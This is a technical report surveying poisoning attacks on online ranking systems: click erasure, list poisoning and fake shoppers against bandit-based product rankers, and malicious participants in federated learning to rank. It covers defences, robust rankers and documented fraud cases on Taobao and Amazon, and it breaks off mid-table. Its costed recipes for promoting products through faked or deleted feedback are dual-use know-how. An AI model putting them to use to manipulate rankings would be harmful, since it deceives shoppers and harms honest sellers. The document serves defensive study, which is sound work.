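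Regret measures how many clicks the ranker loses by not always showing the best list. If the best list earns 0.9 clicks per visit and the ranker's lists earn 0.8 on average over 1,000 visits, the regret is 100 clicks. A good ranker makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of visits.

The notation o(T) stands for any quantity whose share of T shrinks to zero as T grows. For example, 3,000 × ln T is about 4% of T when T is a million rounds but only 0.006% when T is a billion. An attack succeeds if the target item gets its place in T − o(T) rounds, which is nearly all of them in the long run, and the attacker makes only o(T) changes, so the average number of changes per round falls toward zero.

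Zuo and colleagues aim to get the target anywhere among the K items, whereas Wang and colleagues aim for first place. This difference matters for a shopper, who may never look at the fifth item, but it matters less if a language model reads all K texts.

### Giving items the benefit of the doubt

A ranker that always showed the items with the best averages could drop a good product after a few unlucky visits. Many online rankers avoid this with an upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average of any item they know little about:

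index = average click rate + 1.5 × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the current round and N is the number of times the ranker has shown the item. Suppose that by round 1,000 a flea collar has 160 clicks from 400 showings. Its average is 0.40 and its bonus is 0.20, so its index is 0.60. A flea spray with 30 clicks from 100 showings has a lower average, 0.30, but a bonus of 0.39, so its index is 0.69 and the ranker shows it again. If the spray is worse, more showings will shrink its bonus until the collar ranks above it.

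Researchers call such learning problems "bandits", after slot machines whose payouts a gambler can only learn by playing.

### Erasing rivals' clicks

Zuo and colleagues start with a page that shows one item at a time. The attacker sees every click and can delete it before the ranker records it. The attacker leaves the target item's clicks alone and deletes enough clicks on each rival to keep that rival's recorded average below a cautious estimate of the target's click rate by at least D, a margin the attacker chooses.

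The ranker will still try a rival occasionally, but only while the rival's bonus makes up for the gap. This requires

1.5 × √(ln t / N) > D

and therefore N < 2.25 × ln t / D². Zuo and colleagues round 2.25 up to 3 and add one showing for the start, when the ranker tries everything once. With L − 1 rivals, the ranker chooses the target at least this many times, with high probability:

T − (L − 1) × (1 + (3/D²) × ln T)

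With L = 10, D = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, each rival gets at most about 4,146 showings. The nine rivals together get at most about 37,300, which leaves at least about 962,700 for the target. The attacker can erase at most one click per showing of a rival, so the attack needs at most about 37,300 erasures.

The guarantee is stronger over longer runs. Over 100 million rounds, the limit rises only to about 49,700 erasures, or 0.05% of rounds. But over 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a maximum of 24,900 showings for the rivals, which is more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

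A larger margin makes the ranker drop rivals sooner. Doubling D to 0.2 cuts the rivals' showings over a million rounds to about 9,300. But a rival's click rate can't fall below zero, so the proof seems to work only if the target's own click rate is higher than D, a condition the theorem doesn't state. For a target that only 3% of customers click, D would have to be below 0.03.

### Why yes-or-no clicks need a new method

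Earlier attacks on bandits assumed that the attacker could subtract any amount from a reward. They don't work on clicks, which can only be 0 or 1.

Suppose a rival has 10 recorded clicks from 50 showings, exactly at the attacker's limit of 0.20. Several customers then ignore the target, and the limit drops to 0.15. The next time the rival is shown, a customer clicks it. The record would be 11 clicks from 51 showings, but the new limit allows only 51 × 0.15 = 7.65. An earlier attack would subtract the excess of 3.35 and record the click as −2.35, which is not a valid value in any click log.

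Zuo and colleagues solve this with "conservative estimation". The attacker adopts a new limit only if a valid change can meet it, and otherwise keeps the last limit that a valid change could meet. The old limit of 0.20 allows 51 × 0.20 = 10.2 clicks. The attacker needs to remove 0.8 of a click, so it rounds up and erases one whole click.

Keeping an old limit is safe because it already allowed for random variation in clicks. With high probability, it was at least D below the target's true click rate, and that rate hasn't changed. The attacker may have to alter more clicks with this method in short runs, but the difference disappears as T grows.

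### From one item to a list

The list must show K items, so the attacker can't push down everything except the target. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose K − 1 other items at random and protect them along with the target. The attacker erases clicks only on the remaining L − K items, until the protected items fill the list.

Under the position-based model, the target appears in at least this many rounds:

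T − (L − K) × (1 + ε) / (2 × e² × D²) × ln T

where e is the examination probability of the last place and ε is a small setting of the ranker, 0.1 in the experiments. If 30% of customers look at fifth place, the pet shop's target appears in at least 957,800 of a million rounds. If only 10% do, the guarantee falls to about 620,000. Showings that few people look at teach the ranker little, so it takes longer to give up on the rivals.

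The attack also leaves the order of the protected items to honest clicks, so a target that is less appealing than the others will probably rank last among them.

The cascade model causes a different problem, because the position of the click determines which items count as seen. Suppose 100 customers visit, 40 click something above the target, and 18 of the other 60 click the target. The ranker correctly estimates the target's appeal at 18/60 = 30%. If the attacker erases the 40 clicks, the ranker counts those customers as having seen the whole list and rejected everything. Its estimate then falls to 18/100 = 18%, so the attack harms the item it was meant to help.

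Zuo and colleagues avoid this by having the attacker move a rival's click to the first protected item further down, instead of only erasing it. The ranker then learns nothing about the items below that one.

Their guarantee for the cascade model is weaker. The limit on the rivals' showings becomes

(L − K) × 12 / (p × D²) × ln T

They define p as the product of the click probabilities of the K − 1 most attractive items, which looks like a slip. Under the cascade model, a worse item loses the shop a click only if the customer clicks none of the others, so p should be the product of the probabilities of not clicking. If those four items each have an attractiveness of 0.4, the printed formula gives p = 0.026, which is too small to guarantee anything over a million rounds. With the corrected formula, p is 0.13 and the target is guaranteed to appear in about 36% of those rounds.

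Another version of the attack doesn't require knowing how the ranker works. It erases a fixed share of each rival's clicks, just enough to bring the rival down to the target's level. If customers click a rival 40% of the time and the target 10% of the time, the attacker erases about three-quarters of the rival's clicks, plus a little extra to allow for uncertainty. Zuo and colleagues present this version for any click model, but it doesn't move the erased clicks, so it would seem to cause the same false rejections under the cascade model.

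### How well erasing works in tests

Zuo and colleagues tested the list attacks over 100,000 rounds. One test used 16 items with random click rates and 8 places, and the other used 100 films from the MovieLens ratings dataset and 10 places. They compared their attack with two crude ones. The first erases every click except those on the target. The second protects random companions, as their own attack does, but erases every click on the other items.

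The first crude attack failed even though its cost kept growing in proportion to T. The second promoted the target about as well as the full attack but cost more. These are the savings from erasing only as many clicks as necessary:

| Click model | Random click rates | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 50% | 40% |
| Cascade | about 30% | over 50% |

Most of the attack's success therefore comes from protecting a full list of items, and choosing carefully which clicks to erase mainly saves effort. Both crude attacks are weak baselines, but there were no published attacks on ranked lists to compare with.

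In a smaller test with two items, customers clicked the better one 85% of the time and the target between 3% and 15%. The new attack got the target chosen more often than an adapted bandit attack did, and with fewer erasures. D was 0.1, so the attack seems to help even where the proof doesn't apply.

### Changing the list instead of the clicks

Wang and colleagues also point out that erasing clicks can fail to have the intended effect under the cascade model. Their first attack, list poisoning, changes what users see and does not alter their clicks.

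In the pet shop, the attacker first adds nine worthless products (2K − 1) to the catalogue and puts the four least bad ones on a protected list with the target. When the ranker chooses anything else, such as a good flea collar, the attacker shows the customer one of the five worst products in its place. The customer ignores it, and the ranker records no click for the collar. Eventually the ranker estimates that the best list is the target followed by four worthless products.

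The attacker doesn't have to know the click model, because the feedback comes from real people reacting to a real list. The cost also has a simple limit:

cost ≤ K × regret / g

where g is the smallest loss in expected clicks per round from showing an unprotected item. The attacker intervenes only when the ranker chooses such an item, and under attack the ranker regards those choices as mistakes. A ranker that learns quickly makes few mistakes, so it is cheaper to attack than one that learns slowly.

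This result covers any ranker that shows the best list in the best order in all but o(T) rounds. Some good rankers for the cascade model don't meet this condition, because the order of the K items doesn't affect the chance that a user clicks one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore give a separate proof for CascadeUCB1, a standard UCB ranker for that model.

List poisoning would be hard to hide. Once it succeeds, four of the five products on the page are worthless, and total clicks will probably fall sharply. Wang and colleagues call an attack on clicks stealthy if the number of clicks per round is possible under the click model, but a shop would also notice a drop in sales.

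### Attack, then quit

The second attack by Wang and colleagues targets rankers that make permanent decisions. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else, then stops altering clicks.

One of the attacked rankers, BatchRank, shows every item a set number of times and then checks whether some are clearly better than the rest. If so, it puts the better items in a group above the others and then compares items only within each group. With T = 1,000,000, the first check comes after about 221 showings per item. By then the target has 221 clicks from 221 showings, so BatchRank's lowest plausible estimate of its click rate is 100%, while the highest plausible estimate for an item with no clicks is about 9%. BatchRank therefore puts the target alone in the top group, which reserves first place for it.

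Honest clicks can't reverse this. BatchRank never compares the target with the other items again, so it doesn't matter if every later customer ignores the target. The attack takes at most

T₁ = 16 × L × ln T

rounds, which is about 2,200 for 10 items and 11,100 for 50.

TopRank, the other ranker attacked, records which items have beaten which and stops comparing two items once it has decided between them. Under its decision rule, 34 clicks on the target and none on its rivals are enough to settle the comparison in the target's favor over a horizon of a million rounds. With 50 items and 5 places, the target initially appears in a tenth of the lists, so collecting those clicks would take about 340 rounds. The theorem sets T₁ at about 4,100 to allow for bad luck.

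A UCB ranker recovers from an attack more easily, because an ignored item's bonus slowly grows until the ranker tries it again. Wang and colleagues tested two simple attacks on UCB rankers, each lasting about 2,000 rounds. One erased all clicks on rivals and the other added clicks on the target. Neither kept the target in first place. The comparison with attack-then-quit isn't quite fair, since that attack does both at once.

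The main experiments used 50 items and 5 places, with both random click rates and MovieLens data, and averaged results over ten runs. Attack-then-quit put the target first in nearly every round against BatchRank and TopRank. List poisoning worked on all five rankers tested, but often more slowly. Against BatchRank and TopRank, the target at first took the top place in only about 20% of rounds, as expected if the ranker was still shuffling five protected items. Under the position-based model, TopRank took about 500 rounds to settle on the target and BatchRank about 60,000.

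### Who could do this?

Wang and colleagues compare click poisoning to click farms, which pay people or run bots to click. The comparison doesn't fit well because a click farm can add visits but can't see or delete other customers' clicks. Someone with access to the shop's click log could see and delete them, but could probably also change the ranking directly.

The comparison of list poisoning to a malicious browser extension is better, since an extension can change a page before the user sees it. But it affects only people who installed it. Suppose customers click a rival 40% of the time and the target 10%. An extension on 5% of devices could lower the rival's recorded rate only to about 38%. To bring it down to the target's 10%, the attacker would have to control three-quarters of the devices.

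Adding visits can have the same effect as erasing clicks, but it takes more work. If the rival has 400 clicks from 1,000 showings, 3,000 fake visitors who don't click on it will lower its click rate from 40% to 10%. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bot that repeatedly makes a competitor's advertisement appear and never clicks on it. A click farm might even come close to attack-then-quit on a new page with few real visitors, because it could supply most of the early clicks.

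In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit feedback in every round. Their attacker can only add fake records, and the ranker shows one item at a time. The attacker waits until a rival item has a few hundred genuine records, then adds enough fake negative ones to push its average well below the target item's.

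UCB rankers can recover in principle, but they may take longer than any operator would wait. If an item has 400 records and an average 0.3 below the target's, its bonus won't close the gap until about round 8.9 million (e¹⁶).

Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular as the target. Over a million rounds, the ranker chose the target 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake records was added at random times, the ranker chose the target only 0.02% of the time, probably because many of the fakes arrived after the popular films had built up long genuine records. Limiting the attacker to batches of ten didn't reduce the success rate.

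These results make the threat more credible, but they don't carry over directly to ranked lists. The fake users can give feedback on any item at any time, which fits reviews better than clicks. In a ranked list, a bot can skip an item only if the ranker shows it first. The experiment also had no filter for fake accounts.

An operator could look for sudden changes in an item's click rate. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that raises an alarm if an item's running averages at different times are too far apart to come from one fixed rate. The paper concludes that the test easily detects most earlier attacks on single-item bandits.

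Their proof doesn't help much with clicks, because it requires the first recorded reward to exceed the target's average by about 1.8 (for ten items and a false-alarm rate of 5%), and a click counts as only 1. An operator could still run the test, and it would probably catch attack-then-quit, because the target's click rate drops from 100% to its true value when the attacker leaves. Steady erasure from the first round would leave less of a change to detect. In a ranked list, an item's click rate also changes whenever the item moves, so the test would have to correct for position.

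### Rankers built to withstand false clicks

Another defence is to design the ranker so that a limited number of false clicks can't do much damage. Researchers measure an attack by its corruption level C, which is roughly the number of rounds in which the attacker changes the feedback. The ranker usually runs without being given C.

Xie and colleagues run several copies of an elimination ranker at once under the cascade model. The first copy handles most visits, and each later copy handles about half as many as the one before. If the attacker corrupts 1,000 rounds, a copy that handles one visit in 1,024 will receive about one of them. Later copies also need stronger evidence to eliminate an item, and when one does, every earlier copy must eliminate it too. This lets the copies with little corrupted data correct the earlier ones.

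The regret of this ranker, CascadeRAC, grows only logarithmically with T when there is no attack, and in proportion to C when there is one. A second version, CascadeRKC, does better but must be given C in advance.

The proof may have a gap. It assumes corrupted rounds fall on the copies at random, but the attacker in this model sees each list before deciding whether to change the feedback. An attacker who could tell which copy produced a list could give false clicks only to the slow copies.

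Xie and colleagues tested the rankers on 500 items with 5 places over a million rounds. The attacker erased clicks on everything except the least attractive item in 100,000 of those rounds, either in ten separate blocks or all at the start. The table shows the regret, so lower is better:

| Ranker | Attack in separate blocks | Attack at the start |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC | 2,499 | 68,876 |
| CascadeRAC | 4,930 | 72,468 |
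| CascadeUCB1 | 23,290 | 134,457 |
| RBA | 31,318 | 81,415 |

Early false clicks remain a serious problem even for CascadeRAC, a ranker built to resist them. Compared with RBA, an older ranker designed for clicks that follow no stable pattern, CascadeRAC had 84% lower regret when the attack came in blocks, but only 11% lower regret when it came at the start.

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the UCB approach but replaces the simple average. Its ranker, M²UCB-V, randomly divides an item's records into blocks and takes a majority vote in each. It then estimates the item's click rate from the share of blocks in which clicks are the majority. With blocks of five and a true click rate of 30%, that share is about 16%, so the ranker converts 16% back to 30%. False records change the result only in blocks where the vote is close.

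In this report's notation, with L for the number of items, the regret is at most proportional to

L × C + L × ln T / gap

where the gap is the smallest difference in click rate between an item that belongs in the best list and one that doesn't. False clicks add to the regret here, whereas in the guarantee for CascadeRAC they multiply a term that already contains the gap and the list length. With no attack, the regret grows as slowly as for the best ordinary rankers.

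If the guarantee holds, attacks that corrupt few rounds, like those from 2023, can't keep a poor item in the list. Suppose the target loses the shop 0.2 clicks per round, or 200 million clicks over a billion rounds. With 10 items, and ignoring constants, the attacker would have to corrupt about 20 million rounds. Against an ordinary single-item UCB ranker, an attacker could succeed with about 56,000 erasures under the bound by Zuo and colleagues. But the proof contains a constant factor of 10,000, so the guarantee is probably of little use for a page with only a million visits.

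Ghaffari and colleagues compared M²UCB-V with other algorithms, including CascadeRAC, at ranking 529 Philadelphia pizza restaurants from Yelp, 500 MovieLens films and 500 artists from the music site LastFM. Each test used lists of ten and ran for 40,000 rounds. The attacker reversed all the observed feedback in up to 25% of rounds, starting with the first. M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens whenever the attacker corrupted between 5% and 25% of rounds. On LastFM, CascadeRAC did slightly better when the attacker corrupted 20% or more. In a representative set of tests, M²UCB-V had 91.6% less regret than CascadeRAC.

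Neither team tested its ranker against the attacks from 2023. Xie and colleagues used plain erasure, which can fail under the cascade model, and Ghaffari and colleagues reversed everything without favouring a particular item. A careful attacker might do more damage with the same number of changes. Both rankers assume the cascade model, and Xie and colleagues leave the position-based model to future work.

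## Fake shoppers and the ranking of products

Unlike the attackers in the 2023 papers, a click farm can only add its own visitors. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues had already studied this weaker attacker in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020). They proved that a small number of fake shoppers can spoil a product list for millions of real ones, and they designed two rankers that recover from such an attack. Court cases and news investigations have established that sellers buy fake clicks and fake orders, but there is much less evidence of how far these purchases move a product up the list.

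### What a shop learns from one visit

Customers scan the list from the top, as in the cascade model, but one who doesn't like a product may also give up and leave, with a probability q that depends on the position. The chance of reaching third place is therefore

(1 − a₁) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − a₂) × (1 − q₂)

where a is again the attractiveness of the product at each position. If every product appeals to 40% of customers and 20% of the disappointed ones leave at each step, only 23% of customers ever see the third product.

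Under the cascade model, a click counts for the clicked product and against those above it. If a customer looks at two products and leaves without clicking, the shop records two rejections. The shop has to know where the customer stopped looking. Golrezaei and colleagues consider this realistic on phones, where customers have to swipe to see more.

F of the T visitors are fake. A fake shopper sees the same list as everyone else and can click one product or leave without clicking. Leaving counts against every product the fake shopper appears to have looked at. The shop can't tell fake shoppers from real customers. Regret includes only the clicks lost from real customers.

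The model does not include purchases. If each customer bought at most one product, a shop could treat purchases the way it treats clicks in the model, but fake orders cost more than fake clicks and can also bring fake reviews. Golrezaei and colleagues leave both issues to future work.

### How a thousand visits can bury the best product

Suppose the pet shop sells only a flea collar and a flea spray. Every customer who sees the collar clicks it, and half of those who see the spray click it. Customers look only at the product on top. The shop expects T = 8.9 million visits and uses a UCB ranker with a slightly different bonus from the earlier one:

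index = average click rate + √(ln T / N)

Since ln T is 16, the bonus is 4/√N, where N is the product's number of views.

The spray's seller sends 1,024 fake shoppers before any real customers arrive. The first 512 click nothing, so the ranker alternates between the two products. The other 512 click the spray whenever it is on top, and never click the collar. If the spray wins the first tie, the records develop like this:

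| Point in time | Collar: clicks / views | Collar's index | Spray: clicks / views | Spray's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 512 fake shoppers | 0 / 256 | 0.25 | 0 / 256 | 0.25 |
| After 1,024 fake shoppers | 0 / 256 | 0.25 | 512 / 768 | 0.81 |
| After 1,000 real customers | 0 / 256 | 0.25 | about 1,012 / 1,768 | 0.67 |
| After 1 million real customers | 0 / 256 | 0.25 | about 500,512 / 1,000,768 | 0.50 |

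Real customers gradually correct the spray's inflated record, but its index settles at 0.50, still above the collar's 0.25. Nobody looks at the collar any more, so its record never changes. The shop loses half a click per visit, or about 4.4 million clicks in all, because of 1,024 fake visits. In some UCB rankers, the bonus grows with the number of rounds so far, but here that would bring the collar back only after about 6 × 10²⁷ visits.

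Golrezaei and colleagues prove the general result for this two-product shop. About 4 × (ln T)² fake shoppers are enough to make the loss grow in proportion to T. They point out that fake clicks on the spray alone wouldn't work. A product with too high an estimate goes on top, where real customers soon correct the estimate, so the attacker also has to ruin the collar's record.

The damage is permanent only because no customer looks at the second-ranked product. If one in ten customers who reject the spray went on to see the collar, about 5% of visits would produce a genuine click on the collar, and it would return to the top after roughly 3,400 real visits.

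 Products on the fifth page of a large shop are in more lasting danger than a product in second place.

### A ranker that knows the number of fake shoppers

The first robust ranker, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), needs F in advance. Golrezaei and colleagues suggest that a shop could estimate it from past data, even if it can't identify individual fakes. FAR doesn't try to learn exact click rates. It only decides, for each pair of products, which one customers prefer, and it gives every product a range of plausible click rates:

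average ± (√(ln(2L²T²) / N) + F / N)

where L is the number of products. The first term allows for chance. The second allows for the worst that F fake shoppers could have done to N records. FAR ranks the collar above the spray for good only when the bottom of the collar's range is above the top of the spray's.

After the attack on the pet shop, the collar has 256 views, so F/N is 1,024/256 = 4. Click rates only range from 0 to 1, so FAR cannot yet determine which product is better. While a pair is undecided, FAR puts the product with fewer views first. This keeps bringing the collar back to the top, where real customers click it. Once each product has about 16,400 views, FAR has almost certainly ranked them correctly.

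The guarantee is

regret ≤ F + 1 + the sum over all pairs of max(8F, 128 × ln(√2 × L × T) / gap)

where the gap is the difference in click rate between the two products. For the pet shop, this limits the loss to about 9,200 clicks, compared with 4.4 million for the UCB ranker.

FAR's protection against fake shoppers slows learning, and the slowdown grows quickly with the number of products. Ten products make 45 pairs, so each fake shopper could cause the loss of up to 361 real clicks. Setting F high slows learning even if no fake shoppers come. With F set to 10,000 and a gap of 0.1 between two products, FAR may need 800,000 views of each to decide which is better. Until then, it continues to rank the worse product above the better one some of the time. If the operator sets F too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

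### A ranker that doesn't know the number

The second ranker, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), runs several copies of its learning algorithm at once and picks one at random for each visit. As in the later CascadeRAC, each copy gets about half as many visits as the one before, so copies further down the sequence learn more slowly but get fewer visits from fake shoppers. The idea comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), which dealt with choosing one item at a time.

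Each copy keeps its own record of which products beat which. When a slow copy records a result, all the faster copies add it to their records. If a fast copy's record then contains a contradiction, such as the collar beating the spray and the spray beating the collar, FORC discards that copy and every faster one. The next remaining copy takes over their visits.

Slow copies would take too long to learn from their own visits alone, so they also train on records from the faster copies, which are given much less weight. Copy 10, which gets one visit in 1,024, counts each of these records as 1/1,024 of a visit. A million visits to the faster copies, 1,000 of them fake, therefore add the equivalent of about 977 visits, about one of them fake. This roughly doubles the copy's data.

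In this model, the attacker decides whether to send a fake shopper before FORC picks a copy, so FORC assigns the fakes to copies at random. This avoids the apparent gap in the proof for CascadeRAC. In practice, a fake shopper could see the list before deciding how to behave.

FORC's regret is at most proportional to

(L² × F + ln T) × the sum over all pairs of ln(L × T) / gap

In this guarantee, the number of fake shoppers multiplies the ordinary loss from learning, whereas in FAR's it is mostly added separately. With the constants from the proof, the limit for the pet shop is about 119 million clicks, more than the number of visits. For 1,024 fake shoppers, the guarantee becomes informative only after about 300 million visits.

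FORC's caution also weakens its guarantee when there are no fake shoppers. At a million visits, that guarantee is about 20 times weaker than FAR's with F set to zero. Ghaffari and colleagues note that FORC falls short of the best possible learning speed on honest clicks. They didn't include FORC in their experiments.

### Twenty thousand fakes among two million visitors

Golrezaei and colleagues tested the rankers on ten invented products over 2 million visits. Customers looked only at the top four places and clicked each product they saw with a probability between 2% and 30%. The attacker had about 20,000 fake shoppers, or 1% of all visits, and wanted to get the sixth- and seventh-best products into the top four. Three-quarters of the visitors were fake until the attacker ran out of fake shoppers, after roughly 26,000 visits. As in the pet shop, the fake shoppers withheld clicks from better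 products and clicked the ones they were promoting.

Over 100 runs, CascadeUCB did best at first because it settled on an order quickly. But that order put the promoted products in the top four, and CascadeUCB kept losing clicks until the end. FAR and FORC started more slowly but eventually found the right order. FORC had lower regret than FAR, even though only FAR had information about F.

One run shows how FORC recovered. After 50,000 visits, copy 1 had wrongly placed the promoted products on top, while copy 4 had no verdicts yet. By 150,000 visits, copy 4 had correctly ranked the best product above the sixth-best. FORC added this verdict to copy 1, where it contradicted an existing one, and therefore discarded copy 1.

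The proof doesn't explain this success. It relies on a copy slow enough to receive only a few fake shoppers. Here that would be copy 15, which handles only about 61 of the 2 million visits. Copy 4 must have received about 1,240 fake shoppers. It probably recovered because it had also served about 8,100 real customers by visit 150,000.

FORC's advantage over FAR is less certain. Both rankers used narrower ranges than their proofs require, and FAR's range allowed for only half of the fake shoppers. Golrezaei and colleagues report that narrowing FAR's range further made it more likely to settle on a bad order, so the comparison depends on these settings. The attack was also designed to fool UCB rankers, and an attacker who knew about FORC might spread the fake visits differently. Nobody seems to have tested that.

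### Fake orders on Taobao

The best-documented cases come from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, and involve fake orders instead of fake clicks. In "brushing", a merchant pays people to order and praise a product, and often sends them an empty parcel. Jin, Yang and Hosanagar (2023), in *To Brush or Not to Brush*, name higher search rankings as a key reason for the practice, since products that sell more are more likely to rank high.

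In October 2017, a Hangzhou court ordered a brushing company, Hangzhou Jianshi, to pay Alibaba 202,000 yuan (about $30,500). According to court documents cited in *Alibaba wins case over fake reviews, sales* (Zhou, 2017), 3,001 shops had asked the company for fake orders and comments. The company had earned 360,000 yuan in fees over about 18 months, or around 120 yuan per shop. The shops presumably paid for the fake purchases as well, but the fee alone would deter few sellers.

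Another Hangzhou court sentenced the operator of a similar service to five years and nine months in prison, according to Sixth Tone's *In Judicial First, Man Imprisoned for Fake Taobao Reviews*. He had earned more than 900,000 yuan by June 2014.

These two cases prove that companies sold fake orders on a large scale. The reports don't give any product's position before and after the fake orders, so they don't prove that the orders raised a product's ranking. TechNode (2016) says that sales volume, ratings and reviews together determined Taobao's search results, so fake orders likely affected rankings, but the article doesn't measure the effect.

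The clearest change in ranking was a drop. Sixth Tone also describes a shop owner who paid for fake orders and reviews at a rival's shop in 2014. Taobao concluded that the rival was cheating and lowered its search ranking, which cost the rival an estimated 159,000 yuan. The ranking fell because of a penalty for fraud, not because a ranker had learned from the fake orders.

A more recent attack is closer to the fake shoppers who withhold clicks. In 2023, an umbrella seller in Zhejiang province received over 1,600 orders that the buyers cancelled for a refund right after dispatch, along with more than 100 bad reviews. The provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2024) reports that the umbrella fell from first to second place in its category and that the shop's monthly sales dropped by 1 million yuan. The newspaper blames the attack for the fall in rank, which is plausible, though a one-place drop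 could have other causes.

### Paid clicks on Amazon

The nearest match to the model is a click farm in northern Bangladesh, which the Wall Street Journal exposed in 2018. According to MediaPost's summary of the investigation, *Amazon -- Once Again-*, dozens of young men sat in small rooms with 30 computers each, typed search terms into Amazon and clicked the products they were paid to promote. MediaPost says such clicks raise a product's ranking, but gives no measurement.

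US regulators have acted on fake reviews, but the evidence about ranking is similarly thin. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the maker of a weight-loss product had bought five-star reviews on Amazon. The website that sold the reviews had promised to help products rank better in Amazon's search, according to Ad Law Access' *FTC Announces Settlement Involving Fake Amazon Reviews* (2019). That promise was the seller's own advertising, and no court tested it because the case was settled.

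Shopping sites mostly respond by punishing the sellers who appear to benefit. Sixth Tone reports that in one month of 2016, Alibaba lowered the search rankings of more than 22,000 shops for fake transactions and closed another 6,000. The 2014 sabotage case shows the weakness of this approach, because a site can't easily tell who paid for a fake order. FAR and FORC avoid the problem by limiting the influence of fake shoppers without identifying or punishing anyone.

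## Malicious participants in the federated training of a ranker

In federated online learning to rank, each participant trains a copy of the ranker on its own searches and clicks, then sends only the updated model to a server, which combines the copies into a new shared ranker. This suits hospitals, for example, which may want a joint ranker for finding patients with rare conditions but can't share their records. A shop can search its click log for fake shoppers, but a federated server has no central click log and has to judge participants by their models alone.

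*An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) tests malicious participants who try to make a federated ranker worse for everyone rather than promote a particular document. Two attackers among ten participants did serious damage when honest users clicked carelessly, but it took more attackers when honest clicks were reliable.

### How the server learns without seeing clicks

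In each round, each of the ten participants runs five searches with the shared ranker, adjusts its copy and sends back the weights. The server then averages them:

new weight = (weight from participant 1 + … + weight from participant 10) / 10

Each participant trains its copy of the ranker on comparisons between results. If a user looks at two results and clicks only the second, training raises the second result's score relative to the first. To correct for position bias, the ranker orders its lists partly at random and gives less weight to comparisons from the order it was more likely to show. If it is three times as likely to put A above B as the reverse, comparisons with A above B get a weight of 1/4 and those with B above A get 3/4, so both orders count equally on average.

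The ranker works like a reranker and takes each query-document pair as a row of 46 to 700 numbers. Wang and Zuccon tested a linear ranker, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a small neural network with 64 hidden units. The attacks affected both similarly.

They ran 10,000 rounds on each of four public datasets, ranging in size from MQ2007, with 1,700 queries, to Istella-S, with 33,018. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, adds results for the datasets that the original paper left out, and these results show similar patterns.

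### Poisoned clicks

The datasets contain human relevance labels but no clicks, so the researchers simulated three kinds of honest user and one malicious kind. These are the click rates for the three datasets with five relevance levels:

| User | Clicks an irrelevant result | Clicks a perfectly relevant result | Stops after clicking a perfectly relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0% |
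| Navigational | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| Informational | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Malicious | 100% | 0% | Never clicks one |

The malicious participant reverses the perfect user's clicks, then trains its copy in the normal way.

With navigational or informational users, attackers making up 20% of participants significantly reduced ranking quality. With perfect users, only a larger share of attackers caused considerable losses. Informational users were the easiest to attack on all four datasets.

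Simple arithmetic shows why. When a user looks at one relevant and one irrelevant result, the average push in the right direction equals the difference between the two click rates. That is 1.0 for a perfect user, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for an informational user and −1.0 for an attacker. Averaged over all ten participants, the push is:

| Attackers | Honest users are perfect | Honest users are informational |
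|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Two attackers remove 40% of the useful signal from perfect users but 60% of it from informational ones. Four attackers outweigh six informational users. Navigational users click almost as accurately as perfect ones, but they usually stop at the first good result, so they provide fewer comparisons per search, while attackers go through all ten results. This sketch leaves out partly relevant documents and the correction for position, but it fits the pattern Wang and Zuccon found.

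The simulated attackers also know the relevance label of every document, which real attackers would not know. *A Large-Scale Web Search Dataset for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025) provides data made for this kind of system, but nobody seems to have used it to test an attack.

### Poisoned updates

A malicious participant can also ignore the clicks and alter the weights it sends. Wang and Zuccon show their losses only as curves, but *Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for both kinds of attack on a very similar system, with three attackers among ten participants. In its update attack, each attacker reverses the sign of every weight, multiplies it by a random number between 1 and 2, and adds noise.

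They scored the lists that users saw during training by nDCG@10 and added up the scores, with later lists counting slightly less. The table shows how far the total fell compared with a system without attackers. The first figure is for poisoned clicks and the second for poisoned updates:

| Honest users | MQ2007 | MSLR-WEB10K | Yahoo | Istella-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 16% / 39% | 20% / 40% | 7% / 24% | 19% / 46% |
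| Navigational | 44% / 47% | 33% / 34% | 21% / 22% | 51% / 58% |
| Informational | 52% / 40% | 46% / 35% | 25% / 22% | 61% / 62% |

With perfect users, poisoned updates did two to three times as much harm as poisoned clicks. With informational users, poisoned clicks did more harm on three of the four datasets.

The reversed weights damage the ranker by undoing its training. If seven honest participants send a weight w and three attackers send −1.5w, the average is (7 − 4.5)/10 × w, or a quarter of w. In every round, the shared ranker therefore loses about three-quarters of what it has learned, however good the honest clicks are. Smaller weights also bring the scores closer together, which makes the lists more random.

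### Four safer ways to combine updates

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that a single faulty machine can skew a plain average arbitrarily. For example, if nine participants send 1 and the tenth sends −11, the average is −0.2.

Wang and Zuccon tested four replacements, known as robust aggregation rules. Suppose that eight honest participants send 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for one weight, and two attackers send −3. The honest average is 0.55, but the attackers drag the overall average down to −0.16. The four rules do much better:

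| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Adopt the one model closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.50 |
| Multi-Krum | Average the models with the best Krum scores, here eight | 0.55 |
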